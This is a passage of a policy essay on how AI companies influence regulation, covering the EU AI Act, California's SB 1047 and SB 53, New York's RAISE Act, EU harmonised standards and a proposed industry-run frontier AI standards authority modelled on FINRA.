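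Deterrence is hard to observe because it consists mostly of bills that nobody introduces. The little available evidence points against it. Thirteen days after Bores lost, Pritzker signed the Illinois law, which goes further than New York's by requiring outside audits. By December, members of Congress had made three proposals stricter than any law a state has passed. Bores also attracted more than $10 million in support, so a legislator who considered only his defeat would have misread the race.

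### How the European rules changed

A better test of influence is to compare versions of a law and see which duties lawmakers removed. The EU AI Act went through several versions, and its rules for general-purpose models changed more than almost any other part.

The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose AI models. In December 2022 the member states' governments proposed extending the duties for high-risk products to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. The European Parliament's version, in June 2023, covered every "foundation model", whatever its size, and required developers to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts and register the model in a public database. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. The compromise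 of December 2023 gave all general-purpose models some transparency duties and reserved the duties on testing, incident reports and security for models trained with more than roughly 10^25 operations.

Companies pressed for changes at several points. In a September 2022 paper to European officials, which Time magazine later obtained, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. The Parliament's text of June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and it matched some of OpenAI's other requests. But Google, Microsoft and people with no stake in the outcome had made similar arguments.

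A challenger to the established companies also lobbied for changes. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts on industry influence, two of whom mentioned Cédric O. He had been a senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry before he co-founded Mistral, a small French developer, and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. An expert from a European think tank also described industry attempts to widen the Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise its compute threshold so that the Act covered fewer of those models.

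The final text of the EU AI Act is weaker than the Parliament's version for most general-purpose models but in some respects stricter for the largest. It is much stricter than the Commission's original proposal, which did not address these models. Its heavier duties fall on the companies that train the largest models, so the late changes favoured Mistral over OpenAI and Google, though Mistral could also cross the threshold for those duties as it grew.

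### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Amendments weakened California's SB 1047, and the governor then vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

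In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener changed it. It wanted the state to punish companies whose carelessness led to a disaster, rather than enforce detailed rules beforehand, and it objected to a proposed new agency. In August legislators dropped the agency, limited penalties to cases where a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care". Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said publicly that the amendments addressed Anthropic's main concerns, which makes this the clearest link between a company and a change of text in any of these laws.

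Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a rule based on a model's size and cost would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

That reason fits badly with his signing SB 53 a year later, since that law also starts at 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, and it doesn't ban releasing a dangerous one. Developers have 15 days to report serious incidents, instead of the 72 hours in SB 1047. Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, while SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $140 million for a $1.4 billion training run.

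Some academics and politicians, as well as companies, had asked for something milder. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of academics, whose June 2025 report recommended starting with transparency. One of the group's leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had opposed SB 1047 in print. Some members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed it. The text of SB 53 does not show whether Newsom listened to the industry, to these academics and politicians, or to both.

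### What New York gave up

The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul's amendments also replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test.

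However, the amendments also created the new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the final law could be stricter than it looks if that office uses its powers fully. The amendments also kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, although California's law allows 15 days.

| Change | Strictness | Large or small developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, June to December 2023 | Weaker for most models, stricter in some ways for the largest | Favours small ones |
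| SB 1047, August 2024 amendments | Weaker | Little difference |
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Weaker | Favours small ones slightly |
| RAISE, passed version to final | Weaker, apart from the new office | Favours start-ups with little revenue |

The main late changes to these laws did not burden small developers more than large ones. If large companies were using their influence to shut out rivals, the changes should have done so.

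A former congressional staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested that large companies like rules that write into law what they already do, as SB 53 does. Removing the audits and the ban on dangerous releases brought the law closer to the large developers' existing practice, so the amendment could weaken the rule and still preserve a small advantage for them.

### How companies exert influence

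Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who worked on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They approached no one who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, companies argued that regulation would let China win, or published voluntary safety policies that became the starting point for legislation. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important channel, but their view is now out of date because of the $180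 million in election money since then.

Most of the experts worried that influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI developers weren't seeking protection from rivals because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. That was reasonable in early 2024 but is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which still holds at the frontier.

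Most of the 17 experts interviewed did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. Their answers help identify the channels of influence that experts notice, but interviews can't measure how well each channel works. The sample was also skewed toward people the researchers could reach.

Public comments offer firmer data. When an American agency plans a rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. A company could try to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match, a tactic researchers call information capture. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 40 federal consultations on AI. They gathered 13,698 comments, removed short notes, duplicates and mass mailings, and used a language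 model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

The results were roughly the opposite of what the theory predicts. A business comment of typical length cited about 4 sources, compared with almost 10 for a university comment and about 9 for one from a civil society group. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses also didn't stand out for citing their own work. Of 779 organisations of all types, 38 produced more than half of the self-citations, and more of those 38 were civil society groups than any other type.

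Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations mostly lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Larger members may have more control over these associations.

The study measures what commenters supplied and doesn't test whether officials acted on it. Companies that can meet officials privately have less need to cite sources in their written comments. In many of the consultations, officials also asked for information without proposing a rule, so companies often had no draft to change.

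In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested directly whether comments influence federal rules. They compared the drafts and final versions of more than 30 rules with almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to move their rules toward what business commenters asked for, but not toward what others wanted. None of the rules concerned AI, but they were binding and had details that companies cared about, and the same will be true of the regulations that New York's new office adopts.

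### Why a matching text proves little

Suppose that an industry asks for ten changes to a bill and the final law contains six of them. If legislators would have made five of the six anyway, lobbying accounts for one. In symbols, the influence of a request is

P(change | request) − P(change | no request)

Comparing drafts shows how a proposal changed after the industry lobbied, but not how it would have changed without lobbying. To estimate that, a researcher needs similar proposals that the industry left alone, or at least some requests from people without the industry's resources. Yackee and Yackee examined such requests, so their study is more informative than a list of passages that match what the industry asked for. It isn't conclusive, because businesses may ask for changes that agencies find easier to make.

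Companies gave money and attention to politicians who already agreed with them, so a favorable vote after a donation may reflect a prior opinion. Access to officials is also weak evidence of influence. Wei and colleagues mention that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023 were with industry. That large share is a concern for anyone who thinks officials should hear from other people, but officials also need technical facts that only companies have, and EU negotiators still agreed on binding rules that December.

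Agencies can quote a comment without accepting it. Tran and colleagues cite a researcher named Love, who examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies respond at length to well-resourced groups because those groups might sue.

A study of drafts can also miss influence, even a great deal of it. If legislators leave a duty out of the first draft because they expect a fight, no later version will show its removal. Influence counts as capture only if the result also harms the public. Wiener amended SB 1047 partly because of Anthropic, but someone who thinks the amendments improved the bill would not call them capture.

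### Which way the pressure ran

Most of the documented pressure sought weaker or fewer rules. This includes the larger share of the election money, OpenAI's paper to European officials, Mistral's lobbying and the opposition to SB 1047 from four of the best-funded organisations in the industry. Every law in the table above lost duties before its final version. These cases come from different countries and involve companies with different business models, so they probably reflect a general tendency.

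There is much less evidence of companies pushing for rules that rivals would find hard to meet. Some members of Congress suspect Anthropic of doing this. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Salop and Scheffman showed that companies often do have this incentive. But Anthropic's clearest effect on legislation was to soften SB 1047, and its $40 million supports state laws that exempt nearly all of its smaller rivals. Better possible examples are Anthropic's campaign for tighter chip controls, which would hold back Chinese competitors, and the leaked federal draft with the 10^25 threshold. Neither has yet changed an AI safety law.

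So far, companies' lobbying and election spending have mostly kept AI rules weak. This somewhat eases the concern about lock-in, because weak rules give established companies little advantage to defend. The concern would grow if the rules became stricter. A fund that raised more than $100 million to stop new AI laws could also spend money to block changes to existing ones, and by then its donors might have an advantage to protect.

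## How technical standards become legal duties

Companies can influence an AI law by lobbying the legislature and by helping to write the technical standards that supply its details. In the EU, a company that follows some of these standards gains legal protection.

The EU's first AI standards cover "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers of frontier models have a Code of Practice instead, though the AI Act allows harmonised standards to replace it later. The high-risk standards are still worth following because one of them has now gone from statute to legal effect.

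### One requirement, from statute to practice

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its product and for deciding who is responsible for what. The article lists the topics the procedures must cover but doesn't specify how thorough they have to be. A company that makes hiring software couldn't tell from the text whether annual testing is enough.

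The EU has filled gaps like this with harmonised standards since 1985. For Article 17 the steps were:

1. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, which Euronews (2025) describes as consisting of 34 national standards bodies, to write standards for the Act.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafted one on quality management.
3. In late 2025 CEN and CENELEC prepared to open the draft to a public enquiry. National bodies vote at this stage, and anyone in a member country can comment without belonging to a standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains.
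4. The finished standard, EN 18286, came out in the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*.
5. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had cited it, which made it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

A standard has legal effect only once the Official Journal cites it. EU law then presumes that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers, which is called the presumption of conformity. A company may ignore the standard, but then it has to persuade regulators that its own procedures are just as good. Most companies will probably follow the standard instead, so it works much like a duty even though it is voluntary. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) calls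 harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

The European Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it had already rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as a shortcut for Article 17. It ruled the standard unsuitable because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition, a company could have weighed harm to job applicants against its own profits. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites an expert on the committee who said that large American technology companies had pushed for ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

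The companies lost that argument, which is decent evidence that the Commission's review can stop a standard that favors industry too much. But the dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year.

### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies appoint the experts on JTC 21. A company that pays its national body a membership fee can ask to join the delegation. A company with offices in several countries can do this in each one. The experts draft standards in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. The national delegations cast the votes. The EU pays for four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests, but these organisations have no vote. Commission officials attend as observers.

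The time required is a bigger obstacle than the fees. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings while collecting feedback is a full-time job. One expert from a nonprofit waited nine months for access to the documents. Experts also usually pay for their own travel. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), most experts described the barriers to civil society groups as prohibitive. EU grants help, but the trade union confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, not just AI.

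An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. With so few writers, a company that can spare one engineer full-time may influence the text more than its share of the seats suggests.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they belonged to the committee.

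| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, although more than half of the corporate members worked for European companies.

The committee's own questionnaire, from March 2025, seems to contradict Corporate Europe Observatory's count. The European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right, because the questionnaire may have treated consultants as independents. If Corporate Europe Observatory's sample were classified that way, 62% of it would fall outside industry. The disagreement may therefore depend on whom the consultants work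 for, which they don't have to declare. Neither count covers all the experts, who number more than 200 according to the Commission.

Member counts also don't show how members behave. One expert recalled an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who made very similar points and, it turned out, all had the same line manager. But large companies don't control every important post, since the small-business association leads the working group for the quality management standard.

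Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the process was secretive and unbalanced. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman found that the Commission meaningfully reviews each standard before approving it, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

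### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the AI standards by August 2025. Smith, who writes a newsletter on the subject, attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources, the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory, and requirements that no existing standard covered. One of those requirements was protecting fundamental rights. Unlike the flammability of a toy, the acceptable level of bias in a hiring tool has no established measure.

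In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures and set a new target of the last quarter of 2026 for the standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of experts who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, it skips the usual formal vote. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which gives the committee more time.

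When a draft takes the fast track and skips the formal vote, the committee saves comments from the public enquiry for the next version. The first version may therefore gain legal effect with a mistake that an outsider spotted during the enquiry. Companies will then buy software, train staff and hire auditors to fit that version before the correction arrives, and the effects could last for years.

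### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU chose a faster process for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Model developers also met the chairs in workshops that other participants could not join. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accused large technology companies of using their position to weaken the rules.

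The final text of the Code appeared in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Code doesn't carry a presumption of conformity, but a company that refuses to sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

Independent experts wrote the code, so companies had less control over its wording than they have in JTC 21. But companies gained a different kind of power because the code was voluntary. It would be of little use if the main developers rejected it, so the experts had to write something that most of them would sign.

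The Code is already becoming more detailed. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals with just one commitment, on who inside a company manages the most serious risks. It covers four roles (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and includes a detailed checklist for assigning them. A developer that follows the checklist will hire people for these roles and give them budgets, and may be reluctant to reorganise if the Commission later prefers a different arrangement.

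### International and private standards

European standards are often based on international ones. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards were direct copies of those from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and 81% of CENELEC's came from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled international ones, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. ISO and IEC have a joint AI committee, SC 42, which produced ISO/IEC 42001. At the time of Corporate Europe Observatory's report, a Huawei vice-president chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. A company that helps write an SC 42 standard may later see much of it acquire legal effect in Europe, although the rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that this isn't automatic.

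The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks, but a law can give that guidance legal weight. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to some companies that find their own violations and substantially comply with the latest version of a NIST framework. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests frontier models in partnership with developers. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits tests by the center and its British counterpart with concrete improvements to the company's systems, and describes such work as a foundation for later standards.

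Private groups are working on the next step, which is how outsiders check whether a company meets a standard. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026 with 13 members, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Appia intends to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria for the whole AI supply chain, whereas the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would concentrate on the most capable models. The Illinois law doesn't require auditors to use Appia's criteria, but if they adopted them for the audits that start in 2028, companies would be audited against criteria they had helped to write.

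### How a standard can persist with nobody defending it

Companies might write a standard to suit themselves, but a standard can outlive its usefulness even when nobody wants to keep it. Paul David described how this happened with the usual typewriter keyboard layout in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the machines that most typists could use. Each choice reinforced the other, and David thought this had kept out a faster layout designed by August Dvorak.

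W. Brian Arthur put the idea into a mathematical model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). It can be adapted to two rival templates for auditing AI companies, A and B. Suppose that a company would find B more useful by an amount d. Each additional user of a template adds s to its value, because more auditors learn it and more customers recognise the result. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of companies already using each template, the company chooses A in spite of its own preference when

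n_A − n_B > d/s

If d is $300,000 and s is $10,000, even companies that prefer B choose A once A is more than 30 users ahead, so the lead keeps growing. In Arthur's model, adopters arrive in random order, so chance can give the worse option a decisive lead.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied the people who have already chosen. In *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986), they showed that existing users can hold back a better technology because the first people to adopt it give up the benefits of compatibility. Suppose that ten AI companies use the same outdated set of safety tests. Moving to a better set would cost each company $2 million. It would bring in $3 million if the others moved too, but nothing if they didn't, because customers would go on asking for the old results. If p is the probability that the others will move, a company expects to gain from moving only if

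3p − 2 > 0

or p is greater than two-thirds. All ten companies would be $1 million better off if they moved together, yet they may all stay where they are because each doubts the others. Farrell and Saloner also found that the opposite mistake is possible, when new users rush to a new technology and leave existing users stranded.

Since no company profits from the old tests or lobbies to keep them, this is ossification but not incumbent lock-in.

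### The reply that harmful lock-in is rare

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that a US Navy experiment from the Second World War, the best-known evidence for Dvorak's layout, was badly designed and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. A government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining typists to use the layout.

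Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general argument in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). Many choices look bad in hindsight but were reasonable given what people knew, and the cost of changing course may exceed the benefit. Lock-in is harmful only if people knew of a better option and could have adopted it at a profit. Liebowitz and Margolis thought such cases were rare, because anyone who would profit from the better option has a reason to organise the change. In the example of the ten companies, the total gain from switching together is $10 million, so a firm selling the better tests could insure the first few customers against the risk that the others don't switch and still make money.

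They were probably right about keyboards, and AI research benchmarks also fit their argument. GLUE, a set of language tests released in 2018, became too easy within about a year, and researchers published a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in 2019. No company held a certificate that depended on GLUE, so researchers could move on as soon as they found something better.

A harmonised standard leaves less room for this. A company that adopts a better method before the Official Journal cites it may lose the presumption of conformity, and the method's seller can't replace that protection. But the law provides a remedy that an ordinary market lacks, because the Commission can cite a new version and set a date after which the old one no longer gives the presumption. If companies believe the date will hold, p rises to nearly one and the coordination problem disappears. The committee must first write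 the new version, however, and the Commission must act on it.

### Tests, audits and management systems

How hard an AI standard is to replace depends on what companies have built around it. Tests are the easiest to change, because engineers can often run new ones with much of the same equipment. An audit template is harder, since auditors, customers and insurers have to learn the replacement. A management system is probably the hardest, because it determines what staff do every day.

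ISO published ISO 9001, its general standard for quality management, in 1987 and revised it in 1994, 2000, 2008 and 2015. More than a million organisations hold certificates for it, so wide adoption has not prevented revision. But gaps of six to eight years would be far too long for rules on frontier AI, where models change within months.

Assumptions in AI rules can quickly become outdated. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act, for example, treats a system's risks as fairly stable after release. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, don't fit that assumption. A company that built its management system around pre-release checks would have to reorganise if a new standard required continuous monitoring instead.

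The costs of such a revision would also fall unevenly. Suppose a quality management system costs €250,000 to set up, which is within the range Renda and colleagues estimated for high-risk products. An established company has already paid for one, and a newcomer hasn't. If the revised standard requires a completely new system, the established company has to pay another €250,000. The newcomer pays nothing extra, because it had to buy one system anyway.

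This gives established companies a reason to defend a standard they never asked for, which is how ossification could turn into incumbent lock-in. For a frontier developer, €250,000 is too little to justify a campaign, and most revisions would replace only part of a system. The developer would have a much stronger reason to campaign if its testing and security programme had cost $50 million. The risk is therefore likely to grow as the duties on frontier developers become more expensive.

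### Should companies write the standards?

The best argument for including companies is that they have knowledge outsiders lack. A frontier developer has seen which tests miss dangerous behaviour and which safeguards customers get around, while an outsider might write a requirement that is impossible to meet or easy to evade. The European Commission excludes people with conflicts of interest from its own expert groups, but says that applying the same rule to the standards committee JTC 21 would bar every AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that the process works well for making products compatible and for setting minimum levels of health and safety. The researchers Karen Yeung and Patricia Shaw object to its use for fundamental rights,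 where engineers have no special authority to decide how much harm is acceptable.

The same knowledge gives companies an advantage over their rivals. Kris Shrishak, who took part in the European work for a civil liberties group, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so whoever already has an internal policy can set the framework for the text. As with SB 53, established companies then have less to change than newcomers. The drafting process for the Code of Practice dealt with this problem better than JTC 21's does, because companies supplied information while independent experts wrote the text.

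The European record doesn't yet support another argument made by supporters of standards, that committees can revise them faster than legislatures can amend a law. The AI Act took 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to publication in July 2024, and the first standard took 41 months from the request in May 2023 to its citation in October 2026. Revising a standard should be quicker than writing a new one, and JTC 21 plans to start on the next versions as soon as it publishes the first. The Code of Practice took less than ten months, from September 2024 to July 2025. The drafters had to consult hundreds of participants but did not need their consensus, which probably explains much of the difference.

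## The plan for an industry-run authority on frontier AI

The EU left the drafting of its Code of Practice to independent experts. In the United States, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to set up and fund a rule-writing body themselves, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds to set and enforce rules for its members. Many such organisations answer to a government agency, but this one initially would not.

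An industry-run authority could replace an outdated test within weeks, but it could also let three companies decide which tests their competitors have to pass.

### How the plan lost its government supervisor

The first version of the plan came in June 2026, when Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization that companies would fund and a federal agency would supervise. Its board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model. At first this would mean a model trained with 10^26 operations, but experts would later replace that figure with a test of what models can do. Every year, auditors would check whether members had followed their own safety frameworks, give each company a chance to answer the findings, and then send their reports confidentially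 to the organisation.

Demis Hassabis published a similar plan on 14 July, after talks with the White House, European officials and rival laboratories. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reports that he hoped to launch the standards body by the end of the year. The Trump administration was already considering a similar body. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises American securities markets.

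Officials then circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The order had stalled by 28 August, when *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the delay. A week later, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House was still weighing two models, the industry-funded regulator and a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's.

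Accounts differ on why the order stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes it to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, cites opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. But The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach and did not ask Trump to drop the regulator. If so, he was trying to shape the new body rather than stop it.

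OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李, the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. As of 6 December they had not announced a launch.

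The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself, or how companies would become members. It did not expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers in the first round. Its possible scientific advisers included Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

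### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, gives the clearest public account of how the tests would work:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and a threshold score. Any model that reaches the threshold is a frontier model, whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open. Models below it are exempt.
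2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, deceives people, or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. The body updates its tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first, and retires those that have become too easy.
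5. Taking part is voluntary at first. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can release it in the United States.

Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

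Quarterly updates would directly address the problem of rules that change too slowly. The first European standard for the AI Act took 41 months, and a frontier test that took that long would be useless by the time it was finished. A benchmark threshold also moves with the technology, so it avoids the main weakness of a fixed compute threshold.

But whoever sets the threshold chooses which competitors need approval. Suppose that the leading models score 90 and a cheap open-weight model scores 80. The cheap model would need review under a threshold of 75 but not under one of 85. The companies with the leading models would have a commercial reason to choose 75. They might also have a good safety reason, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which reason had persuaded them.

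The risk of lock-in is greatest when testing changes from voluntary to mandatory. A private body can't stop a company that never joined from selling a model, so mandatory testing would require a law. Kahn (2026) writes in *A FINRA for AI?* that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. That overlooks the electricity industry, where Congress created a similar arrangement in 2005. Neither the securities law nor the electricity law covers AI models, so Congress would probably have to act. If it adopted tests that the founding companies had written for themselves, those tests would bind competitors that had no part in writing them.

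Yoshua Bengio has the opposite worry, that testing might never become mandatory. He told reporters that the plan needs independent audits and a clear route from voluntary to mandatory testing. David Sacks, who accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, thought Hassabis's idea had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. His preference is a little surprising, since a body run by the leading companies seems easier for them to capture than a government agency.

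### How FINRA works and how well

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, fines them and can expel them. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. A member that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. Small, medium-sized and large firms each elect their own board members, and public representatives outnumber industry representatives on the board.

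Critics think FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring brokerages over investors, and its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that some large firms find paying fines cheaper than complying. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", but did not use it in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that works with lawyers in securities cases, identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

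Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru provided less partisan evidence in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). About 7% of the advisers they studied had a record of misconduct. About half of the advisers caught by their firms lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year. Nobody can tell how much worse the advisers would have behaved unsupervised, because there is no similar country without FINRA to compare. But the study was possible because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records. Under Google's proposal, audit reports would stay confidential, so outsiders could not check the AI regulator's work in this way.

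Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, mention a concern that FINRA's public board members drift away from public priorities. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel, argued that a private body was using government power without enough government control. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that Alpine was likely to succeed on one point, and that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The planned AI authority has no agency that could carry out such a review.

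Older financial history is more worrying. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed minimum commissions from 1792. The SEC began to supervise the exchange in 1934, but fixed commissions lasted until 1975, when pressure from large investors, the Justice Department and Congress ended them. Commissions for large investors then fell sharply. The arrangement had enriched members through 41 years of government oversight, although that oversight did give opponents an agency to lobby.

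FINRA also has thousands of members, so no single firm can threaten it much by objecting. An AI authority might have three to six members. If one that provided a third of the funding rejected a new test, the staff would probably look for a compromise. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, concludes from the financial record that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. That seems right to the extent that the regulator depends on its members.

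### Chemicals, reactors and credit ratings

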